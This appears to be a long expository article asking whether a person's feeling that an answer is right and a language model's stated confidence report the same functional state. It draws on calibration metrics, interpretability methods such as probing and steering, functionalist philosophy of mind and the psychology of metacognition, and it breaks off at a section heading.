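# Whether a person's "this feels right" and a language model's "high confidence" report the same internal state

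## The two reports and the terms needed to compare them

In psychology and machine learning, confidence is an estimate of how likely one's own answer is to be correct. Psychologists count people's estimates as part of metacognition, the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also state their confidence, sometimes unprompted and sometimes because a user asks. It is unsettled whether those statements also count as metacognition. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no clear definition of metacognition for a language model.

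Suppose a person is asked "Who directed Fight Club?", answers "David Fincher" and adds "this feels right". The name came with a sense that it was correct, which psychologists call a feeling of rightness, and the person may have no other reason to give. A language model given the same question also outputs "David Fincher", and when the user asks how sure it is, it outputs "high confidence". Such a statement, in words or as a number, is the model's stated confidence. The two exchanges look alike, and the words used to express confidence also have similar meanings in both cases. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes research in which models translated uncertainty phrases into probabilities reasonably close to those people give.

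Two reports can mean the same thing and have different causes. A listener normally assumes that some state of the speaker caused the report. This is a fair assumption about a person, although people sometimes say "I'm sure" out of politeness or bravado. But a model's training text contains many examples of people stating a well-known fact and then sounding certain, and the model may reproduce this pattern without having any such state. For roughly this reason, Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set aside models' self-reports as evidence. They judged it plausible that models have credences (degrees of belief) but found the evidence at the time inconclusive.

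Even if some internal state does cause the model's words, it could be a different kind of state from the person's. Keeling and Street coin the word "schmedences" for states that resemble credences in certain respects without being credences. Brain tissue and computer chips share almost nothing physically, so the comparison makes sense only under something like functionalism, the view that what a state does determines what kind of state it is.

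The accuracy of the report is a separate question. "High confidence" is accurate if most of the answers given with those words are right. A model could pass that test just by imitating a person whose confidence is accurate, a worry that Keeling and Street take from the machine-learning literature. A person can also have a real feeling of rightness while naming the wrong director. So a good record of accuracy does not show that a state caused the report or that the state resembles a human one, and a bad record does not rule out either.

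### How a language model produces its words

A language model takes text as input and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it might give "David" a high probability and "Quentin" a low one. The software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picked "David", the next token will probably be "Fincher". Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a vast amount of internet text. The software picks words of confidence in the same way as every other word. Keeling and Street infer that a single confidence rating is one of several the model could have given, so repeating the question may produce a different one.

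Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then updates the vectors. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part transforms the vector at each position. Both add their result to what is already there. The running total is the residual stream, and the vectors at any given layer are the model's activations. After the last layer the model computes a raw score $x_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

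$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. In an invented example where "David" scores 5, "Quentin" 3 and "Sofia" 2, and all other tokens are ignored, the probabilities at $T=1$ are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At $T=2$ they are about 63%, 23% and 14%. The model is the same in both cases, but anyone who treated these probabilities as its confidence would conclude that it is much less sure at $T=2$. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically $T=1$, is the least arbitrary choice.

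### Reading and changing activations

Researchers can record every activation in a model and overwrite any of them, a degree of access that nobody has to a human brain. Most of the evidence about where a model's stated confidence comes from relies on three techniques that use this access.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records the activations, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits the probe to predict the mark. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations carry information about correctness, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and that it can fit chance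 patterns because there are so many activations. The paper recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

Steering is one such intervention. The researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model is running and looks at how the output changes. The usual recipe for the vector is to average the activations over examples that have some property and subtract the average over examples that lack it. If $h$ is the original activation, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ the chosen strength, the altered activation is

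$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

and, because layers add to the residual stream, the change carries forward to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, made a vector by contrasting cases of high and low stated confidence. On trivia questions the small open model Mistral-7B stated 56.2% on average without steering. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the average rose to 94.5%, and at $\alpha = -0.75$ it fell to 34.5%. A push that works this well shows that the direction can move the report. Whether the model's ordinary ups and downs in confidence travel along the same direction takes further evidence.

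Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some of the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activations had to do with which landmark was named, because the prompts differ only in the landmark. Copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether they are necessary for it. These tests can give different results when a behaviour needs two components at once, because damaging either one breaks the behaviour but restoring only one doesn't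 bring it back. To study confidence, a researcher can copy activations from a run on a question the model gave a high confidence rating into a run on a question it gave a low one, and check whether the rating goes up.

### Calibration and discrimination

So far, "accurate" has referred to two properties of confidence, and confidence can have either one without the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When it is perfect, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which psychologists usually call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. Psychologists measured both in people long before language models existed. Both measurements require only a confidence rating for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct.

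The common summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Zero is perfect.

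For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. For $N_+$ right answers with confidences $C_i$ and $N_-$ wrong answers with confidences $C_j$,

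$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 70% confidence each time, and gets seven right. All ten answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is 0. There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Each pair is tied and counts as half, so AUROC is 10.5/21 = 0.5. The stated confidence matches the model's overall accuracy but doesn't help identify which three answers are wrong.

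Now take a model that also answers ten questions, stating 90% on its five right answers and 80% on its five wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in all 25 pairs, so AUROC is 1. In the 90% bin the gap is |0.9 − 1| = 0.1, in the 80% bin it is |0.8 − 0| = 0.8, and each bin holds half the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.45$$

A user who had learned how often this model is right when it reports 80% would never misjudge an answer, but one who took the 80% at face value would accept all ten answers, including the five false ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an even more extreme case, with 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one.

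Both measures have weaknesses. ECE depends on the bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. With four bins of equal width in the last example, the 80% and 90% answers would share a bin with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.5, and the ECE would drop to 0.35 without any change in the model. AUROC depends on how well the person or model does the task. Whoever has better information for answering also has better information for rating the answer, so a difference in AUROC between a person and a model may only reflect a difference in skill. Servajean and Servajean recommend a correction from psychology, the ratio of a measure called meta-d′ to the corresponding measure of skill, d′. A ratio of 1 means that the person or model used all the information that went into the answers when rating them.

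Real models fall between the two invented ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rate its own answers to 7,858 trivia questions on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model had answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12, which means that stated confidence typically differed from accuracy by 12 percentage points. Their AUROC was 0.71, which means that they gave some, but quite limited, information about which answers were wrong.

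### How people use a model's stated confidence

People who rely on these ratings rarely see the probabilities behind the text, and they read it much as they would read another person's words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments in which participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In one set of experiments, with 179 participants and three models, the researchers had instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was surer, even though the instruction had dictated the wording, which therefore carried no information about how uncertain the model was.

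In the same data, when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the probability the model had given its answer, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People learn from one another to trust a speaker who sounds sure, and that habit helps with a model to the extent that something suitable inside the model determines its wording. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators for chatbots, several participants moved within a single conversation between conflicting accounts of what an AI's confidence represents.

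## When two reports count as reporting the same functional state

Functionalism is the usual reason for thinking that a brain and a computer could share a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains it with a deliberately crude theory of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to make people anxious, believe that their body is harmed and want the pain to stop. It also makes them wince or moan unless a stronger desire prevents it. In humans, some kind of nerve activity presumably plays this role. If a silicon state in a Martian played it too, then on this theory the Martian would be in pain. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that physically different states can realize the same mental state by playing the same role.

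A state's functional role has to include its relations to other mental states as well as to behaviour. Behaviourists tried to define mental states by behaviour alone, which fails in cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where Gene believes it is going to rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. How someone acts on a belief depends on what else they believe and want. The same is true of confidence, since a modest person who is sure of an answer may say only "I think so".

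Hilary Putnam's version of functionalism, from the 1960s, took this into account by comparing the mind to a Turing machine, an idealized computer. A table of instructions describes the whole machine, and each line has the form "if the machine is in state $S_i$ and receives input $I_j$, it goes into state $S_k$ and produces output $O_l$." Putnam preferred a version in which the table gives only the probability of each next state and output. Mental states are the states in the table, but each is a state of the entire system at a moment, which makes it awkward to compare one aspect of two minds. If two people are equally sure that David Fincher directed Fight Club, but only one of them is hungry, their total states differ, and the table has no entry for the confidence they share.

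### Lewis's method and a definition of confidence

Most functionalists now define mental states by a method that Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduced with a detective story. A detective tells an audience that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X gave Z a lead pipe. The audience has never heard the names X, Y and Z before and knows only what the detective has said about them. The detective could have told the same story without those names, beginning "There are three people such that...". That version is the story's Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If it later turns out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, then they are X, Y and Z. This follows from how the detective introduced the names, so nobody has to make a separate decision to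 identify them.

In general, let $\mathbf{t}$ be the list of new terms and $T[\mathbf{t}]$ the theory that introduces them. All the other words in the theory are ones the audience already understands. Putting variables in place of the new terms gives the Ramsey sentence

$$\exists \mathbf{x}\; T[\mathbf{x}]$$

which is true if at least one list of things fits the theory. Lewis held that a theorist who hands out names also implies that only one list fits, and this turns the theory into a definition:

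$$\mathbf{t} = \iota\mathbf{x}\; T[\mathbf{x}]$$

where $\iota$ means "the one and only". Lewis then treated everyday psychology as a theory of this sort. "Pain", "belief" and "desire" are its new terms, and its content is whatever everyone knows about how such states affect one another, what brings them on and what people do as a result.

A small theory of confidence could go as follows. A question leads someone to settle on an answer. Clues in favour of that answer raise their confidence in it, and clues in favour of a rival lower it. When confidence is low they tend to check, hedge or decline to answer, and when it is high they move on and act on the answer. If they want to be frank, they say "I'm sure" in the one case and "I'm not sure" in the other. The mental terms here are confidence, settling on an answer and wanting to be frank. With $x$, $y$ and $z$ in their place, the Ramsey sentence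 is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\;\bigl[\,C(x,y)\wedge A(x,y)\wedge E(x,y)\wedge R(x,z)\,\bigr]$$

with these four conditions:

- $C(x,y)$: clues in favour of the answer that $y$ produces raise $x$, and clues in favour of rival answers lower it.
- $A(x,y)$: questions bring about $y$, $y$ produces an answer, and $x$ belongs to that answer, so that a different answer gets its own level of $x$.
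- $E(x,y)$: a low $x$ tends to cause checking, hedging or withholding of the answer, and a high $x$ tends to cause reliance on it.
- $R(x,z)$: in the presence of $z$, a high $x$ tends to cause words such as "I'm sure" or "95%", and a low $x$ words such as "I'm not sure" or "40%".

Together the conditions describe the confidence role: the 
state's causes, its relation to the answer, its effects on behaviour and its route to a report. Because the same $x$ appears in every condition, a single state must meet all four. If one quantity inside a model determined whether it declined to answer, and an unrelated quantity determined whether it output "high confidence", neither would play the confidence role, because each would meet only some of the conditions.

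Two quantities might also fit the whole role equally well. Lewis thought that if two different trios had carried out the murder exactly as described, "X" would name nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. If the detective instead gets a detail wrong, saying Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is strictly false, but the names still refer to the trio who fit it best, provided they fit closely enough and no other trio fits equally well. Lewis called this a near-realization and admitted that it is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". A language model could hardly match everything people know about confidence, so we could expect to find at most a near-realization in it.

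Functionalists disagree about whether a mental state is a role or whatever plays it. Role functionalists identify confidence with the property of having some state that plays the role, so a person and a model that both have such a state are in the same mental state. Realizer functionalists identify confidence with the state that plays the role, which is a pattern of neural activity in the person and a pattern of activations in the model. On this view, the two have different states that share a role. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), Lewis took the realizer view of experiences, arguing that the name of an experience and a neuroscientist's detailed description can differ in meaning but refer to the same state. By the same reasoning, "the model's confidence" and "this direction in the activations at layer 30" might refer to the same thing. A functional state is by definition identified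 by its role, so the two reports can concern the same functional state on either view.

### How much detail the role should contain

The small theory above uses only what everybody knows. Analytic functionalists think a theory should do this, because they want to capture what words like "confident" ordinarily mean. Psychofunctionalists instead take a state's role from the best scientific psychology, including causes and effects that only experiments can reveal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a scientific theory might distinguish depression from sadness or listlessness even where people could not tell their causes and effects apart by common sense.

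These two approaches can disagree about the same model. An analytic functionalist would conclude that a model meeting all four conditions has confidence. Hypothetically, experiments might show that human confidence depends on how quickly an answer comes to mind. A psychofunctionalist who then included speed in the role would conclude that the same model lacks human confidence, because a standard language model passes every token through the same number of layers and so has no fast or slow first word. Someone might reply that an answer can become settled in an early or late layer, and that this is the model's version of speed. One would then have to decide whether it is similar enough to speed in humans. The disagreement can also go the other way. If ordinary people take it as obvious that confidence is felt, but the best psychology doesn't use that idea, the analytic functionalist may exclude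 a model that the psychofunctionalist would include.

Ned Block called a functional definition too liberal if it attributes mental states to things that plainly have none. His example was the economy of Bolivia, which might happen to have the right pattern of causes and effects. He called a definition chauvinistic if it denies mental states to creatures merely because they differ from humans in ways that shouldn't matter.

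The small theory of confidence is too liberal because it can count a phone's estimate of its location error as confidence, and hardly anyone thinks a phone feels sure where it is. A phone's map shows its owner's position as a dot inside a shaded circle, which grows when the position is less certain and shrinks when satellite signals are good. The circle shows the estimated error for that particular position, and a large error can make the app keep searching or hold back directions. The error estimate meets all four conditions if we are a little generous about what counts as a question and as wanting to be frank.

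Adding detail to the theory excludes the phone but soon excludes people as well. People differ a good deal in how they report confidence, so a theory that fixed exactly which words go with which level would imply that two people who are equally sure and act on it in the same way are in different states if they use different words. Functional definitions are especially prone to this problem because they are holistic. They define each state partly by its relations to other states, which are defined in the same way, so a difference in one can spread to all the others. Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker replied that a creature shares the state if it fits the theory approximately, or fits the part that really defines the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't easy to specify how good the approximation has to be or which part is the defining one.

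The description of inputs and outputs raises the same issue. Lewis wrote of sensory stimuli and motor responses. If those have to be events in sensory receptors and motor neurons, no language model qualifies, whatever happens inside it. Martians would not qualify either, which is a reason to think the description is too narrow. The conditions above instead mention questions, answers and words, which people and chatbots both use.

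There is no single correct level of detail, but some levels are clearly unsuitable. A useful one should count any two ordinary people who are sure of something as in the same kind of state, and should exclude the phone. The phone seems to lack range. People can be more or less sure of answers on any subject, and their confidence affects an open-ended set of choices, such as whether to look something up, bet on it, tell a friend or change their mind. The size of the phone's circle affects only a handful of things that a programmer chose. A language model also answers questions on any subject, so requiring range doesn't rule it out in advance, and experiments can show how many of its choices depend on its confidence. Even at a suitable level of detail, a model may meet some of the four conditions and fail others. A single verdict of "same" or "different" would then hide which conditions it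 met, which is the most informative part of the result.

### Why depending on an internal state is not enough

The fact that a language model's activations cause it to output "high confidence" doesn't show that those words report an internal state, because activations cause everything the model outputs. They would also cause a chatbot to output "I had eggs for breakfast", which is a false claim about a meal and not a report of an internal state. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the general point that an effect doesn't represent its cause just by being its effect.

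If developers train a model to add "high confidence" to every answer, the words depend on its activations in the sense that scrambling the activations would scramble the words. But the words don't vary with anything about the answer, so they carry no information about it. Another model might output "high confidence" after short questions and "low confidence" after long ones. An internal state that tracks question length controls this model's report, and altering that state would change the report. The report might even be fairly well calibrated if short questions happened to be easier. It still wouldn't be a report of confidence, because clues about the answer don't affect the state.

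Unlike the first model's report, the second model's report depends causally on a specific state, so changing the state changes the report. A report is grounded when it depends in this way on the state that its words describe. The second model's report depends on some other state, so it is not grounded. For "high confidence", the state must rise and fall with support for the answer, belong to that answer and influence what the model does with it. In terms of the Ramsey sentence, whatever meets condition $R$ must also meet $C$, $A$ and $E$. A state that produced "high confidence" whenever support was weak would be informative, but it would mislead anyone who took the words at face value, so the report must also track support in the right direction.

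Shoemaker proposed something similar for people's beliefs about their own minds. On this account, people believe they are in pain only if they are in a state that plays the role of a belief and that the pain directly caused. Pain is a state that tends to cause that belief in creatures who have the concept and consider the question. Critics, including George Bealer, objected that this is circular because each definition mentions the other. The Ramsey sentence for confidence avoids that particular circle by listing the words that a report uses, such as "I'm sure", without describing them as reports of confidence. To cover someone who also speaks French, the list would need French phrases too. Whether a model must also detect its own state in a way that outsiders cannot is a separate question about introspection.

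### Whether models have degrees of belief

Confidence in an answer is close to a credence, or degree of belief, that the answer is correct. Researchers routinely write that a model is 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street ask separately what researchers mean by such statements, whether models have credences, and whether the available methods can measure them.

Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean statements such as "The model is 75% confident" literally. The statements look like descriptions of facts, and researchers back them up with measurements. Reading them as shorthand for token probabilities doesn't fit, because researchers attribute confidence in propositions, such as that Fincher directed Fight Club, which are not claims about which token comes next. Reading them as shorthand for a number that happens to be useful doesn't fit either, because many of the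 researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which makes sense only if the models have some.

Many people object to the literal reading. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic dialogue that a blogger named Jessica posted in January 2026, the audience objects to each term the speaker uses, and the speaker retreats from a model's "beliefs" to "belief-like representation" and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors". The speaker makes the good point that the beliefs researchers elicit from people also depend on the method and don't always explain what those people decide.

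Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credence" for a real internal state that helps to explain behaviour, as it does in humans. Economists often use the word for a number they derive from someone's choices, without assuming anything about what goes on inside. A model can have credences in Keeling and Street's sense only if credences are multiply realizable, meaning that different kinds of physical system can have them. This would follow from functionalism combined with the view that the relevant functional states are computational.

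The case for credences, or degrees of confidence, is then an inference to the best explanation. A model can move through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and afterwards describe the layout, perhaps because it has credences about where things are. But it may instead have learned statistical patterns in text that are good enough for the task. Keeling and Street put more weight on probes that predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true from the activations it produces in the model. Even so, the activations could contain information about truth without the model having any beliefs. If a model had desires that were stronger for true propositions than for false ones, a probe would detect that difference just as well. A state that distinguishes true from false also need not come in degrees, so it need not be a credence.

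This assessment dates from July 2024, before Miao and Ungar raised and lowered a model's stated confidence by steering. But their result bears mainly on the fourth part of the confidence role, and a desire that influenced the model's words could pass the same test. Telling a credence from a desire would require testing the rest of the role, namely whether evidence changes the state and whether the state affects how much the model relies on its answer.

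Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the standard ways of measuring them may be inaccurate. One method is to ask the model how confident it is, but a randomly sampled reply is an unreliable guide. Another is to ask the same question many times. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 runs, its credence in that answer is supposedly about 95%. But the experimenter can make the answers more consistent by restricting which tokens the software may pick. In top-p sampling, a common scheme, the software chooses only among the most probable tokens, taking as many as it needs to reach a total probability of $p$. With $p$ close to 0, it nearly always picks the top token, and the model looks certain of everything. Keeling and Street suggest setting both $p$ and the temperature to 1 to avoid this distortion, but add that nobody has explained why the spread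 of answers should reveal a credence even then.

A third method reads the credence off the token probabilities. Ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and take the probability of "Yes". This ignores "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", so one might add up all the affirmative tokens. Some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens, however (the paper's examples include "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so the totals for yes and no don't sum to 1. The natural repair is to divide:

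$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{Yes}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in \text{Yes}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in \text{No}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

where $cr(X)$ is the credence in proposition $X$, $s_X$ is the question about it, and the sums run over every token that means yes or no. Suppose affirmative tokens have 70% of the probability, negative ones 10%, "probably" 12% and irrelevant tokens the remaining 8%. The formula gives 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%. But "probably" is a perfectly good answer to the question, and the formula throws it away together with "Basingstoke". There is no obvious way to merge a 12% chance of outputting "probably" with a 70% chance of outputting "Yes". Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can change all the numbers as well.

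These objections are convincing against the idea that any of the three numbers is the model's credence. They are weaker against a functional approach, which doesn't need a formula for turning token probabilities into credences. It looks for whichever internal state plays the role and treats the three numbers as imperfect evidence of it. The numbers may also conflict, as when a model states 95% but behaves as if it were unsure. Philosophers disagree about the human version of this case, in which people's actions don't match what they sincerely say they believe. The Ramsey sentence alone doesn't settle whether the words or the behaviour should count for more.

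### Whether a model's words report anything

All of this assumes that "high confidence" means something when a model outputs it, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack them. If they are right, a model's statement of confidence is neither true nor false, and there is no second report to compare with the person's.

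Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument for the first premise starts from ambiguity. Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see what the object is. Most people would judge that what Sita said is false, so Sita's intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though the listeners had good reason to understand it the other way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which language is in use. Speakers needn't be able to put the relevant intentions into words. It is enough that the thought they express explains their choice of words.

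The argument for the second premise is based on how models work. Software splits text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. Training rewards only token prediction. The same kind of network can learn from protein structures or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates which of these it is processing.

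The point about "bat" holds only for the model's initial vector for the word. Attention then brings in information from earlier words, so after a few layers the vector for "bat" in a passage about caves can differ from the one in a passage about cricket. That difference doesn't prove that the model means the animal or the cricket bat. But if an intention is just a connection between an internal representation and the words it produces, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose, whether models have intentions depends partly on what their later layers represent, which researchers can investigate.

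Other philosophers reject the first premise, at least for models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss four replies:

- Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to something just by picking up a word from a community that uses it. Lucy, who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except one false statement from a website, still refers to Peano when repeating it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word takes an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor.
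- Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a name refers to whatever was the main causal source of the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that models store no information about the things named, and that a common name such as "Muhammad" may have no main source.
- Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. A model that uses "and" according to the rules of logic would then mean "and" by it. The answer is that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning anything.
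- Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies are meaningful because the originals were. The answer is that a copier preserves meaning, whereas a model is sensitive only to statistics. If the people who wrote the training text had used the same sentences with wildly different meanings, the model would have ended up exactly the same.

Mandelkern and Linzen's reply seems the most promising for statements of confidence, but it is incomplete. If a model inherits the meaning of "confident" from the people who wrote its training text, then "I am highly confident" means the same in its output as in theirs, and it can be true or false. The word's history doesn't show that the model has any confidence. That depends on whether the model has an internal state that fills the confidence role.

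Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They think users pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced the text, and so give it "ersatz meaning". They compare this to reading a sentence into the trail an ant has left in the sand. On their view, "high confidence" could still be a useful sign of an answer's quality, as a thermometer reading is a sign of temperature. An internal state of the model could even play the other three parts of the confidence role, but the model would only be displaying that state, not reporting it as a person would.

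### What the word "feels" might add

Many philosophers think that experiences have a character, often called their qualia, that no description of causes and effects can capture. If they are right, a person who says "this *feels* right" may be reporting something that the Ramsey sentence leaves out.

One argument that states with the same function can feel different uses the case of inverted qualia, in which someone's internal state does everything that seeing red does in other people, but the experience is the one others have when they see green. The equivalent for confidence would be a person who bets on an answer, stops checking it and says "I'm sure", while having the experience that others call doubt. This is harder to imagine than the colour case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even colour inversion may be impossible in humans because the space of colour experiences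 isn't symmetrical and colours differ in their ties to emotion. Sureness and doubt look even less symmetrical, since doubt is typically uncomfortable and pushes people to keep searching.

Block's argument from absent qualia is a more serious objection. Block imagined the population of China duplicating one person's functional organization for a time, with each citizen passing messages by satellite and the whole system controlling an artificial body. He thought it obvious that this system would have no experiences beyond those of the citizens. If he is right, a state can play the functional role of an experience without being an experience.

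Shoemaker replied that absent qualia are impossible, because if they were possible, people would have reason to doubt that their own experiences have any felt character. Daniel Dennett and others think the example is persuasive because people picture the functional role crudely and are prejudiced against minds that are slow or spread out in space. Describing the role in more detail might remove the intuition. But the more detail a functionalist adds, the fewer nonhuman creatures can satisfy it, which brings back Block's charge of chauvinism. Other functionalists grant that people can conceive of a duplicate without experiences but deny that this makes one possible. They hold that people have a special first-person way of thinking about experience, which makes it seem separate from any functional state even if it isn't.

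Neither side's view of the China case settles anything about present language models, because the case concerns a complete functional duplicate of a person, and a model that played the confidence role would share only one of a person's many functional roles. Someone could agree with Shoemaker that every full duplicate has experiences and still have no reason to think that a chatbot does. Someone could also consistently be a functionalist only about credences and, as Keeling and Street point out, accept that models have credences while denying that they could have experiences.

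Block suggested that an experience might be a composite of a felt quality and a functional state. If so, "this feels right" would report both, and a model could match the person in the functional state at most. For a functionalist about experience, there is nothing else to match. Any effect the feeling has, such as leading someone to stop checking an answer sooner, is part of its functional role, so a model without that effect would differ functionally from the person.

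## What produces a person's sense that an answer is right

Psychologists study the sense of being right mostly with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In an example from Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013), people have to work out the price of a ball from two facts: a ball and a bat cost 110 cents together, and the bat is 100 cents dearer. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the answer that immediately comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat 110 cents and the total 120. Many theories of reasoning explain this mistake by supposing that a fast, effortless process always supplies a first answer, which slower deliberation may or may not replace.

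These theories need to explain why a person stops at 10 cents. In 2009 the psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed that the fast process produces both an answer and a feeling of rightness. The person keeps the answer if the feeling is strong and thinks again if it is weak. In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson compare this kind of monitoring to a thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and turns the furnace on or off.

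### From a first answer to second thoughts

A single question can produce several related states. Someone asked "Who directed Fight Club?" may have a feeling of knowing, a sense that the answer is somewhere in memory, before any name comes to mind. Once they think of "David Fincher", their feeling of rightness is how right that first answer feels. If they keep thinking, their confidence rises or falls with each candidate, and their final confidence is their estimate of the probability that the answer they settle on is correct. A feeling of error is the sense that something went wrong. Ackerman and Thompson leave open whether it is a separate feeling or a very weak feeling of rightness. A chatbot usually states its confidence after a complete answer, so the timing of its statement is closer to that of a report of final confidence than to that of "this feels right".

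Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook tested the 2009 proposal in 2011 with a two-response design that other researchers have since adopted. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, often under a deadline, and rate how right it feels. Then they get the same problem again, with as much time as they want to rethink their answer. People gave higher ratings to answers that came quickly, and after a high rating they spent less time rethinking and changed their answer less often. *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) reports that the link between ratings and rethinking has appeared in several kinds of problem, including syllogisms, where people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises.

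A later experiment with the same design shows roughly how large these effects are. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) gave 48 syllogisms to 40 students. When students changed an answer, they had rated it 3.9 out of 7 on average and spent about 20 seconds rethinking. For answers they kept, the figures were 5.4 and about 11 seconds. They changed between 15% and 19% of their answers, depending on the condition. Within each student, the correlation between the rating and rethinking time averaged −0.44. The correlation between the rating and the time taken to begin the first response was only −0.17, so speed accounted for about 3% of the variation in how right an answer felt. Either speed is a rough measure of ease or the feeling has other important causes, and probably both are true.

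Both the feeling that an answer is right and the time spent affect when someone stops working on a problem. According to Ackerman's Diminishing Criterion Model, people lower their standards as time passes. Early on they answer only if their confidence is high, and later they accept answers they would have rejected at the start. Their final confidence can be as low as 20%, even when the experimenter allows them to say "I don't know". So two people with the same confidence may behave differently because one has been working on the problem longer. A test of whether a state affects behaviour the way confidence does has to account for that time.

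### Ease and familiarity

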